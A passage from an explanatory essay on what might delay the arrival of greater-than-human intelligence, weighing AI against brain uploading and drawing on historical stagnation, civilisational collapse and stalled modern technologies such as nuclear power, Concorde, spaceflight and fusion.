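If only the AI software is late, uploading arrives first and limits the delay to 15 years. Late scanning alone has no effect, because AI would have come first anyway. If both are late, the delay is the full 30 years, which illustrates Bostrom's point that a long delay requires both routes to fail. Late chips hold up both routes but delay the surge by only 20 years, because the AI software would not have been ready for the first ten years of the chip delay anyway.

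If uploading stays on schedule, a problem that affects only AI can delay the surge by at most 15 years, the gap between the two routes. How much protection uploading actually offers therefore depends on how far it is behind AI. The summary of Bostrom's book puts the arrival of the technologies for uploading at very roughly the middle of this century. Chalmers is less optimistic. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, allows a second century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and adds a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits these are rough guesses, and he means them to be conservative. But if uploading did take until 2200, a thirty-year software problem would delay the surge by the full thirty years. Uploading would still be a good reason to doubt a permanent halt, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a delay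 of decades.

### Barriers at the same time and in sequence

The last row of the table has two 30-year barriers but a total delay of only 30 years, because engineers and programmers work on their problems at the same time. Similarly, five obstacles to AI that would each take twenty years to overcome may take only twenty years in total, rather than a century, if people can work on all five at once.

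Barriers do add up when one job cannot start until another is finished. Suppose programmers need the new chips before they can begin, the chips arrive in 2035, and the software takes ten years, so that AI still arrives in 2045 if all goes well. If the chips are thirty years late and the software takes thirty years longer, the chips arrive in 2065 and AI arrives in 2105, sixty years behind schedule. Uploading would arrive first, in 2080.

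For genetic enhancement, Bostrom allowed five to ten years to learn enough about the genetics of intelligence to select embryos effectively, ten years for many parents to adopt the method, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and start productive work. The total is 35 to 45 years, and he concluded that such methods were unlikely to affect society much before the middle of the century. A ten-year delay in the genetic research would delay every later stage by ten years, and more money would not make the children grow up faster.

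### Shared and single-route barriers

Some barriers hold up every route, but others block only one and leave the rest open. Broderick and Chalmers both listed things that might prevent a surge, but neither distinguished between these two kinds of barrier.

Broderick's "No Spike" options include a catastrophe that ends or cripples civilisation, and a future in which technology continues at its usual pace. The second is an outcome, so some barrier would still have to cause it. He also considered that AI might reach human level and then stall. Evolution has produced nothing cleverer than us in the last 100,000 years, so perhaps brains like ours are close to a limit.

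Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles concern intelligence itself. We might be near its upper limit, as in Broderick's stall, or unable to build anything cleverer than ourselves, or each improvement might lead to a smaller one. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total would never exceed about 21%. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves itself does not improve others, so that programs become brilliant at writing programs but no better at science. Manifestation obstacles arise when people or machines could create more intelligent systems but don't.

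Chalmers calls the causes of that last failure "defeaters". Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of interest or a decision to prevent the work. Difficulty alone is not a defeater, because people who have not yet worked out how to build something do not have an ability they are failing to use. Chalmers allows for difficulty in his timetable, arguing only that human-level AI will come within centuries if there are no defeaters. A fifty-year delay caused by hard problems would be compatible with his argument.

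| Barrier | Raised by | Routes it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide disaster | Broderick, Chalmers | Shared |
| Limits or diminishing returns above human intelligence | Broderick, Chalmers | Shared, at least in part |
| Abilities that do not improve together | Chalmers | Mainly AI |
| Shortage of energy or other resources | Chalmers | Shared if every route needs the resource |
| Lack of interest or demand | Blackford, Chalmers | Usually single-route |
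| Prohibition | Chalmers | Depends on what it covers |
| Unsolved problem in AI software | Bostrom | AI only |

Uneven abilities are mostly a problem for AI, because an upload would start with the ordinary human mixture of abilities. Limits just above the human level would affect every route, because neither a program nor a copied engineer could design anything better. Even so, such a limit might not prevent a surge. Chalmers points out that modest gains in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit.

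Chalmers regards manifestation obstacles as the most serious group. Among structural obstacles, he worries most about diminishing returns. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he says it is far from obvious that there will be any. If he is right, the length of a delay depends heavily on what people object to. A law against training large AI systems would leave uploading legal, while a law against creating any greater-than-human intelligence would cover both routes and perhaps genetic enhancement too.

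Lack of interest may also disappear once a technology works. Bostrom cites American polls on in vitro fertilisation. A few years before the first "test tube baby" was born in 1978, only 18% of people said they would use it for infertility. Shortly after the birth, the figure was 53%. People who find uploading repellent today might feel differently after meeting an upload, although uploading is a much bigger step than a fertility treatment.

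### The chips that most routes need

The most obvious weakness in the claim that the routes are separate is their shared reliance on computer hardware. Vinge wrote in 1993 that three of his four possible routes, all but biological enhancement, depended in large part on better computers. In another version of the essay, he added that the biological route also depended on them indirectly. Uploading needs powerful computers as well, so it is a poor fallback if chip problems delay AI.

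The routes may not need equally good chips, however. In the invented example, AI can use the chips of 2035, but uploading needs those of 2050. Suppose chips stop improving in 2036 for thirty years. If the software for AI arrives on time, the surge still comes in 2045. If the software is also thirty years late, uploading can no longer shorten the delay, because the chips it needs will not exist until 2080. The surge then comes in 2075, thirty years late instead of the fifteen it would have been if chips had kept improving. So a stall in chips could cause a long delay without holding up AI, by removing the alternative.

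Chips and software are also less separate than the example implies. Bostrom suggests that massive amounts of hardware could, to some extent, make up for a lack of mathematical insight, since programmers could let a computer search for solutions they did not understand. Researchers also need powerful chips to test their ideas. If the last ten years of software work had to wait for the chips, a thirty-year delay in chips would delay the surge by thirty years, and AI would lose the ten years of slack it seemed to have.

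## Societies that stagnated or collapsed

A barrier that stopped technological progress in general would delay every route to the surge at once. No such barrier has arisen since the Industrial Revolution, but before then whole societies went for centuries with little technical progress, and some lost techniques they already had.

### China after the Song

Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China was probably the most technically advanced country in the world. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022) lists blast furnaces, movable type, the magnetic compass, water-driven clocks and water-powered textile machinery among the technologies of the time. Registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. The economic historian Eric Jones sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution in this period.

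Song China's inventiveness did not last. In 1127 invaders from the north took the capital, Kaifeng, and carried off a great astronomical clock that the official Su Song had built. The Song court moved south and tried to build another, but failed. The Mongols conquered the south in 1279. A farming handbook of 1313 still described a water-powered machine that spun thread on 32 spindles, but such machines later went out of use. Farmers went on adopting new crops, and the population reached about 400 million by the mid-nineteenth century, but major inventions were rare for some five hundred years.

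Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science arose in Europe even though China had been better at applying knowledge of nature until about the fifteenth century. This became known as the Needham question. In answering it, he emphasized the role of the imperial bureaucracy, which kept merchants from gaining the influence they had in Europe.

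The historian Mark Elvin gave an economic explanation for China's technological stagnation in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973), which he called the high-level equilibrium trap. Chinese farmers became so productive that they got nearly as much from the land as anyone could without modern science. The population grew until it consumed most of the gain, which left little surplus per person to invest or to spend on manufactured goods. Labour became cheap while land, timber and metal became expensive, so labour-saving machines were hardly worth their materials. Good markets and cheap water transport relieved local shortages that might otherwise have prompted invention. In Elvin's account, China could not easily escape the trap without technology from outside, which arrived in the nineteenth century.

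In 1995 the economist Justin Yifu Lin objected that wars and epidemics had reduced China's population several times after the Song, leaving more land per person. If Elvin were right, labour-saving invention should have revived at those times, but it did not. Lin argued instead that early inventions came from the trial and error of farmers and craftsmen, so China had an advantage because it had many of both. It lost this advantage once Europeans began to invent through systematic experiment, partly because its civil service examinations rewarded able people for mastering the classics.

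Other critics doubt that China's path needs a special explanation. Nathan Sivin, a historian of science, compared the Needham question to asking why your name is not on page 3 of today's newspaper. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and access to land in the Americas. Later estimates of wages and output date the gap earlier, but they don't change the general point that sustained rapid progress was the exception before 1800.

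Rodriguez finds no consensus on what caused the Industrial Revolution, and the answer affects how fragile rapid progress is. Some scholars think growing markets were enough, so Rome or Song China could have industrialised with better luck. Others think plentiful natural resources were also necessary, and a third group adds unusual institutions and a culture that rewards invention. If the third group is right, a disaster could interrupt progress for a long time even if it left the machines intact.

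### The Roman West

In the first two centuries AD, the city of Rome had about a million inhabitants. It did not pass that figure again until the 1930s, according to the endnotes to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill.

Britain lost more of its crafts than Italy did. In the fifth century, British potters stopped using the wheel and builders stopped using mortared stone and brick. The potter's wheel took about three hundred years to return. Rodriguez says that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still there to study. That date, the year of the patent on Portland cement, is a little late, because the English engineer John Smeaton made a mortar in the 1750s that hardened under water. Even so, Europeans went well over a thousand years without building in concrete on the Roman scale.

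The instructions for making Roman concrete survived, because the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to mix lime with volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples, and monks copied his book throughout the Middle Ages. But few rulers could pay for huge buildings, organise the workers or ship the ash. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes a similar point, that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

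Historians disagree about why the western Roman economy shrank. Bryan Ward-Perkins blames the fifth-century invasions and adds that Roman prosperity made the damage worse. People had bought good pots and tiles from distant specialists for generations, so when trade failed, nobody nearby knew how to make them. Henri Pirenne argued that Mediterranean trade survived the invasions and broke down only with the seventh-century Arab conquests. Bostrom summarises a more general theory by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in which societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure. Each addition brings a smaller return than the last, and a society that cannot cut back eventually collapses.

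The eastern half of the Roman Empire survived, and Constantinople's engineers built the dome of Hagia Sophia in the 530s. Western Europeans later learned paper-making and Indian numerals from the Islamic world. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that the fall of Rome helped bring about the Industrial Revolution because it left Europe with many competing states.

### Tasmania and the size of a population

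Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but none at sites from roughly the last 3,500 years. Tasmanians also stopped eating fish about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders lacked the boomerangs, nets and barbed spears that people used on the mainland.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that there had been too few Tasmanians to keep difficult skills going. In his model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, by a typical amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

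Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

A larger population includes more lucky or gifted learners, so its best performer is better and the next generation has a better model to copy. Skill holds steady at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The critical population is about 1,700 if α/β is 8 and about 4,500 if it is 9. Tasmania may have had around 4,000 people, who would keep a skill with a ratio of 8 but gradually lose one with a ratio of 9. These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian tool.

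Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, argues that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) object that people often learn from their parents rather than from the best performer available. In support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools across ten island societies in Oceania and found more kinds of tools, and more complex ones, where populations were larger. The common story that Tasmanians forgot how to make fire is doubtful because it relies on the reports of a few European visitors. Rodriguez repeats it in a 2021 interview.

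British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803, and violence and disease killed most of the Aboriginal population within a few decades.

A group of Inuit in north-west Greenland lost important technology for about forty years. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and the survivors could not work out how to make them. They went without until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again in the 1860s. Without the migrants, the loss might have been permanent.

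### Inventions that came late

Technology can also stand still because nobody has an idea that seems easy in hindsight. *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024) gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which lets one labourer carry what two carry on a stretcher. The Chinese had it by the second century AD, but clear evidence of it in Europe begins only around 1200, although Europeans had been making carts for thousands of years. Perhaps labour was too cheap for anyone to care, or perhaps people had the idea but it didn't spread. Greek building records from the fifth century BC mention a one-wheeled vehicle that may have been a wheelbarrow.

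The late arrival of the flying shuttle is harder to explain. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the cross-thread, through the loom by hand, and wide cloth needed two people. In 1733 John Kay of Lancashire added a track, two boxes and a cord, so that one weaver could send the shuttle across by pulling the cord. Weavers had had the necessary wood and string for thousands of years. The historian Anton Howes concludes that looking for improvements is an unusual habit, which people mostly pick up from other inventors. Opposition may also have played a part, since weavers feared for their jobs and Kay ended up in France.

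Even if such inventions are inevitable, as Ogburn and Thomas thought, they can take many centuries to appear. These cases are weak evidence for a similar wait in AI, though, because thousands of well-paid researchers are now looking for the ideas needed to advance AI, while hardly anyone was trying to improve the loom in 1500.

### Regional stoppages in a connected world

The stoppages in China, the Roman West and Tasmania were all regional. Bostrom says that every historical collapse was also local, and that other advanced societies survived to continue where the failed ones left off. Greece is another example. Its palace societies fell between about 1200 and 1150 BC, and the Greeks stopped writing. Some four centuries later they adopted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept writing throughout that period.

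This pattern is partly due to geography. China, Rome and Tasmania had little or no contact with one another, so they could hardly have failed together. The nearest thing to global stagnation is most of human history, when progress everywhere was too slow to notice within a lifetime and a society could not learn from its neighbours if none of them was ahead.

A stagnant society recovers much faster when it has contact with a more advanced one. Jehn estimates that the first transition from a pre-industrial economy to a rich modern one took about 500 years, starting around 1500. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years because it could use what other countries had already worked out.

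Today's connected world protects knowledge better than the ancient world did. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. *What We Owe The Future* gives a more cautious figure of at least 230,000 in such countries, based on limited data. Either figure makes it very unlikely that humanity would again forget how to make concrete. If a government now bans a technology, much as Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms, its many rivals can preserve that technology.

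But connection also spreads failures. A disease can reach every continent within weeks, and a factory may depend on parts from a dozen countries. Ward-Perkins's explanation for the loss of pottery in Roman Britain would apply much more strongly to computer chips, which no country can make entirely alone. Connected societies also tend to copy one another's methods and mistakes.

Other regions therefore now protect more against technology being forgotten, but less against a disaster or mistake that affects everyone. They also protect a surge less than they protect older technology, because nobody yet has greater-than-human intelligence for others to copy. If a catastrophe hit the leading countries hardest, survivors elsewhere would have to catch up with them and then finish developing that intelligence.

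### Repeated collapse

In Vinge's "Wheel of Time" scenario, natural disasters and human weapons repeatedly bring down civilisation despite the best planning, and people recover each time. He thought this much more plausible than a long peaceful golden age, but he admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", including how far people would fall or how long they would take to recover. On his graph of technology against population, even the Black Death is barely visible. His preferred remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements in space, which would restore some of the separateness that protected earlier civilisations from one another's failures.

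Bostrom argues that such a cycle is unlikely to go on forever. Whatever caused the collapses would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, because a single one that escaped would end the pattern. It would have to be something that no civilisation could learn to prevent, but that was never severe enough to kill everyone. The cycle would need "a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that always turned civilisation back at about the same level of development and never let it fall too far.

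That is a good argument against an endless cycle, but one collapse and recovery would be enough for a delay. Bostrom allows that people might spend many millennia rising and collapsing before they escaped the cycle. The cycle might also end in stagnation. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but she is much less sure about many times. Each recovery might then reach a lower peak than the one before until development levelled off, which would not require a balancing mechanism.

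### How long recovery might take

Estimates of recovery time depend mostly on how much survives. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez starts from a very pessimistic case in which people lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because people developed it independently in several places soon after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once. She guesses that the right conditions for industry would take 10,000 years to arise on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

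She then estimates how much faster things would go the second time:

| What differs after a collapse | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

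Multiplying the low figures gives about 3, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing her two waiting times by these numbers gives her results of 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the worse one. Most of the acceleration comes from the row for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the range for the better case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

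Rodriguez now describes the draft as outdated and thinks long stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time. In the interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she had estimated that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most.

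Jehn instead estimates recovery time by adding up typical historical durations. Moving from hunting and gathering to farming takes about 2,000 years, building a complex pre-industrial society another 2,500, and industrialising 500. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He assumes a favourable climate. He also makes little allowance for surviving books and tools, so his figure is probably too high for a collapse that leaves libraries standing. He doubts whether survivors would industrialise again.

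MacAskill starts with a milder case, in which 99% of people die but farming and much knowledge survive. That would leave about 80 million people, roughly the world population of 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart and manuals to read. A Happier World, a video series that summarises his chapter, concludes that society would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries.

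These hopes owe a lot to Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild after a pandemic. Most of the steps are surprisingly simple. For example, survivors can fire clay bricks, build a rough kiln from them, and use that kiln to make the bricks for a better one. But in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell (2015) finds that industrialising without coal and oil would be difficult, because making iron, glass and cement takes very high temperatures. Charcoal could supply the heat if survivors had enough forest.

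An online essay, *Irrecoverable collapse*, argues that people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels, so nobody could industrialise again the same way. Rodriguez disagrees, at least about the present. In 2018 a single open-pit mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. Such coal will help only if a collapse comes before people have burned it.

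### A catastrophe that costs decades

Every estimate above is for a catastrophe that destroys most of industrial society, and nearly all are centuries or longer. A delay of only a few decades would come from a smaller disaster. One can roughly estimate its size from how long an economy takes to regain its former output, assuming progress towards the surge pauses until then.

| Share of world output lost | Years to regain it at 3% growth | Years to regain it at 7% growth |
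|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 10 |
| 75% | 47 | 20 |
| 90% | 78 | 34 |
| 99% | 156 | 68 |

Japan lost about half of its output at the end of the Second World War and regained its wartime peak in less than ten years, so annual growth of 7% or more is possible during a recovery. But Japan could trade with an undamaged United States, and Hiroshima, whose population had recovered by 1955, had help from the rest of Japan. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no undamaged economy to trade with or get help from, and 3% annual growth could be optimistic.

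On these figures, a delay of two or three decades requires the loss of about half of the world's output if growth is slow afterwards, or more than three quarters if it is fast. No loss in modern times has come close to that. *What We Owe The Future* cites World Bank data showing that world output has fallen in only six of the years since 1960 and has always passed its old peak within two years. For the largest losses in the table, steady regrowth is hard to believe. If nine tenths of production disappeared, many supply chains would break completely, and recovery might take closer to the centuries MacAskill describes.

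Economic output is only a proxy for technical progress, and the two can diverge. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, yet it accelerated work on computers, radar and antibiotics. Conversely, a war that did modest damage overall could delay AI for years if it cut off the supply of advanced chips.

A nuclear war could fall almost anywhere in the table. Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that a war between Russia and NATO would directly kill about 51 million people, less than 1% of the world's population. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites estimates of more than five billion casualties. The gap comes largely from famine. Soot from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, though climate scientists dispute how much soot there would be. Even a war with the lower death toll could cause a long delay, since the likely targets include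 many of the countries that lead in AI. Australia and New Zealand might still have plenty of food, since both grow several times what their people eat, but neither has an advanced chip industry.

A severe pandemic would kill the people who run factories but leave the factories intact. Rodriguez says that after a 90% loss, the population could recover in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate in world history, or in about 240 years at the rate of earlier farming societies. The 240-year figure is optimistic because it implies growth of about 1% a year, while *What We Owe The Future* gives an average of 0.04% from 10,000 BC to 1700. At that average, a tenfold increase would take nearly 6,000 years. Survivors with empty farmland and some knowledge of hygiene would surely grow faster than that. They could also restart much of industry before the population recovered, since the world had only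 about two billion people in 1930 and already made cars, aircraft and radios.

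## Modern technologies that stalled for decades

A technology can fall decades behind without a war or a collapse. Since 1945 science has advanced and the world economy has grown many times over. Yet several technologies that experts confidently expected by 2000 arrived late, stayed small or never appeared. Cancelled orders, shrinking budgets and prices that stop falling are better evidence of a stall than a missed forecast.

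### Nuclear power

Between 1970 and 1975, world nuclear capacity rose from 20 gigawatts (GW) to about 92 GW, and the price of oil quadrupled. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave 3,600 GW as its main estimate for 2000, and 5,300 GW as possible if cost were the only consideration. The world had about 350 GW in 2000, about a tenth of the main estimate.

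Goodman and Krymm's estimate required capacity to grow by only 16% a year, well below the recent rate of about 36%. They also discussed financing, licensing and public attitudes at some length. Actual growth was about 5.5% a year. Forecasts can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even when forecasters allow for a sharp slowdown and name most of the right obstacles.

In the United States, nuclear power's troubles began before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for them, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011). About 40% of reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974.

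The largest change was in demand. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year, which adds only a third in the same time. Utilities that had ordered plants to meet doubled demand now had far too many. They normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but Koomey and Hultman found that this margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984. Interest rates also peaked at around 20%, which is especially hard on a plant that costs billions and earns nothing until it runs.

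Individual projects often had several problems at once. A Virginia utility cancelled two reactors at its Surry site in 1977, after demand had dropped sharply. Power Magazine reports that the company also cited labour problems, environmentalists' objections and tighter safety rules.

The industry caused some of the rise in costs itself. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) points out that utilities committed to large reactors before anyone had finished one. Builders sometimes started with only 10% of the design complete. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly level since. China made a growing share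 of the parts itself, kept its rules stable and lent to state-owned builders at low interest. It typically finishes a reactor in five to six years, about half the time France or the United States takes.

China's success has not yet ended the worldwide stall. Nuclear plants generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of the world's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). But the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* shows that capacity stayed at 420 GW because closures offset the 3 GW of new plants. Of the reactors on which construction began in the past decade, 94% had Chinese or Russian designs. More than 30 countries want to triple world capacity by 2050, which would eventually require building at about six times the present rate, according to the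 industry association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*.

The United States has begun to approve new kinds of reactor much faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor in *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). But permitted reactors still have to be built. T&D World reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority got a permit for a small reactor without announcing when it would start building, and Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, describes costs as still high.

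This history is evidence against the idea that when one country drops a technology, a rival will quickly make up for it. Rivals did continue nuclear engineering, and China may soon have more nuclear capacity than the United States, but world capacity is still only about an eighth of what Goodman and Krymm expected for 2000.

### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration later estimated that airlines would want 500 such aircraft by 1990. Boeing designed its 747 so that airlines could easily turn it into a freighter, partly because it expected supersonic aircraft to take the passengers.

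Concorde, a British-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1976. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and the Soviet Union's rival aircraft, the Tu-144, made just 55 passenger flights. The last Concorde retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has entered service since.

The best-known cause of the stall in supersonic air travel is the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which the FAA introduced in 1973 because of sonic booms. But Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect. The airlines may have expected the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970. Still, it did not apply over the Atlantic, and only British Airways and Air France, whose governments had paid to develop Concorde, flew it there. Concorde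 carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. After the oil shock, most travellers preferred cheaper fares to shorter flights.

The ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. A presidential order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal it by that December, and the agency published its proposal in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA calls this only a first step because airliners also need new noise rules for take-off and landing, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The agency hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves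 to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

A pilot can meet the limit by flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the sonic boom back upwards. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025. The method works only up to roughly 1.3 times the speed of sound, so passengers over land would travel at most about 50% faster than they do now. Lifting the ban would enlarge the market, but fuel would remain expensive.

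### Human spaceflight and the cost of reaching orbit

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group under Vice-President Spiro Agnew told President Nixon that Americans could reach Mars in the 1980s. The Moon landings ended in December 1972, and for more than fifty years nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, its government lost the main reason to pay for more missions. NASA's share of federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to 1% in 1975.

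Nixon approved the space shuttle, which was supposed to make spaceflight cheap. NASA predicted a cost of about $10.5 million a flight (about $85 million in today's money) and suggested there could be up to 60 flights a year. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. In 2011, Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly put the average cost over the programme at about $1.5 billion a flight.

Vinge complained in 2007 that putting a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had since about 1980. He called talk of human spaceflight at that price a sham and wanted the cost cut at least tenfold first. He also noticed that high launch prices sustained themselves. Engineers had to make every payload light and extremely reliable, which made payloads expensive too, so few customers could afford to fly anything.

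A small number of flights in turn keeps each flight expensive. If a company spends F a year on factories, staff and launch pads, makes n flights, and spends c on each one, then

cost per flight = F/n + c

With fixed costs of $300 million a year and an added cost of $20 million per flight (invented figures), each flight costs $80 million at five flights a year and $23 million at a hundred. Reusable rockets are likewise expensive to develop and save money only if they fly often.

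Engineers had tried to escape this trap before. The DC-X, an experimental rocket, took off and landed upright in 1993 but could not reach orbit. NASA spent about $900 million on the X-33, a reusable successor to the shuttle, and abandoned it in 2001 before it had flown.

Vinge listed four things that might bring launch prices down: prizes, promises by governments or large companies to buy launches at a set price, a NASA refocused on basic research, and a military arms race. The second, a promise to buy launches, comes closest to what happened. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, first reached orbit in September 2008. That December NASA agreed to pay it $1.6 billion for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010, landed a booster in 2015 and reused one in 2017. From 2019 the company also created much of its own demand by launching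 thousands of satellites for Starlink, its internet service. In 2024 its Falcon rockets flew 134 times.

Falcon 9 had a list price of about $70 million in 2024 and can lift some 17.5 tonnes if the booster lands, which makes about $4,000 a kilogram. Vinge's range is roughly $8,000 to $16,000 in today's money, so customers pay between a quarter and a half as much. SpaceX itself spends less than that. A manager there said in 2020 that a launch with a reused booster cost the company $28 million, which is under $2,000 a kilogram and close to Vinge's tenfold cut if measured from the top of his range. SpaceX has not had to pass on all of the saving because it has little competition.

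The stall in launch prices therefore lasted about thirty years and took roughly ten to end. Cheaper launches have not yet ended the stall in travel beyond low orbit. In early 2026, NASA planned a crewed flight around the Moon that spring and a landing in 2028, but the crew was to fly on a government rocket that NASA cannot reuse. In 2022 the agency's inspector general estimated the cost of each early mission at $4.1 billion.

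### Fusion and molecular nanotechnology

A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In a more careful plan from 1976, American officials expected a demonstration power plant by about 1990 at the highest funding level they considered, and never at the lowest. Later budgets fell below that lowest level.

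So lack of money is part of the explanation, but the physics also proved very hard. For the usual fuel, two forms of hydrogen, the gas must be hot and dense enough for long enough to satisfy approximately

n × T × τ > 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where n is the number of particles per cubic metre, T is temperature (measured in kiloelectronvolts) and τ is how many seconds the gas holds its heat. Researchers improved this product enormously between the 1960s and the 1990s, while the gas kept finding new ways to leak heat. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

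Progress then slowed because the next machine had to be huge. ITER, an international reactor in France, began as a Soviet proposal in 1985. Its managers once planned to switch it on in 2016 and now expect to start research in 2034. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025. Fusion research has revived, but no fusion plant sells electricity, seventy years after Bhabha's prediction.

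Molecular nanotechnology has made less progress towards its original goal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by putting each molecule in place. In 1995 the magazine *Wired* asked several researchers when the first assembler would exist. Drexler answered 2015, but nobody has built one yet.

Governments spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but the US programme that President Clinton announced in 2000 mostly funded new materials, electronics and chemistry, which promised results sooner than assemblers did. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He said their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they were moving, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and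 ribosomes already build molecules precisely. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually do, and recommended experiments.

It is therefore hard to say whether assemblers are late or impossible. Biologists can now design new proteins, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a first step, so an indirect path remains open. But protein design pays for itself through medicine, so its funders don't particularly need to continue to an assembler.

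### AI's two funding slumps

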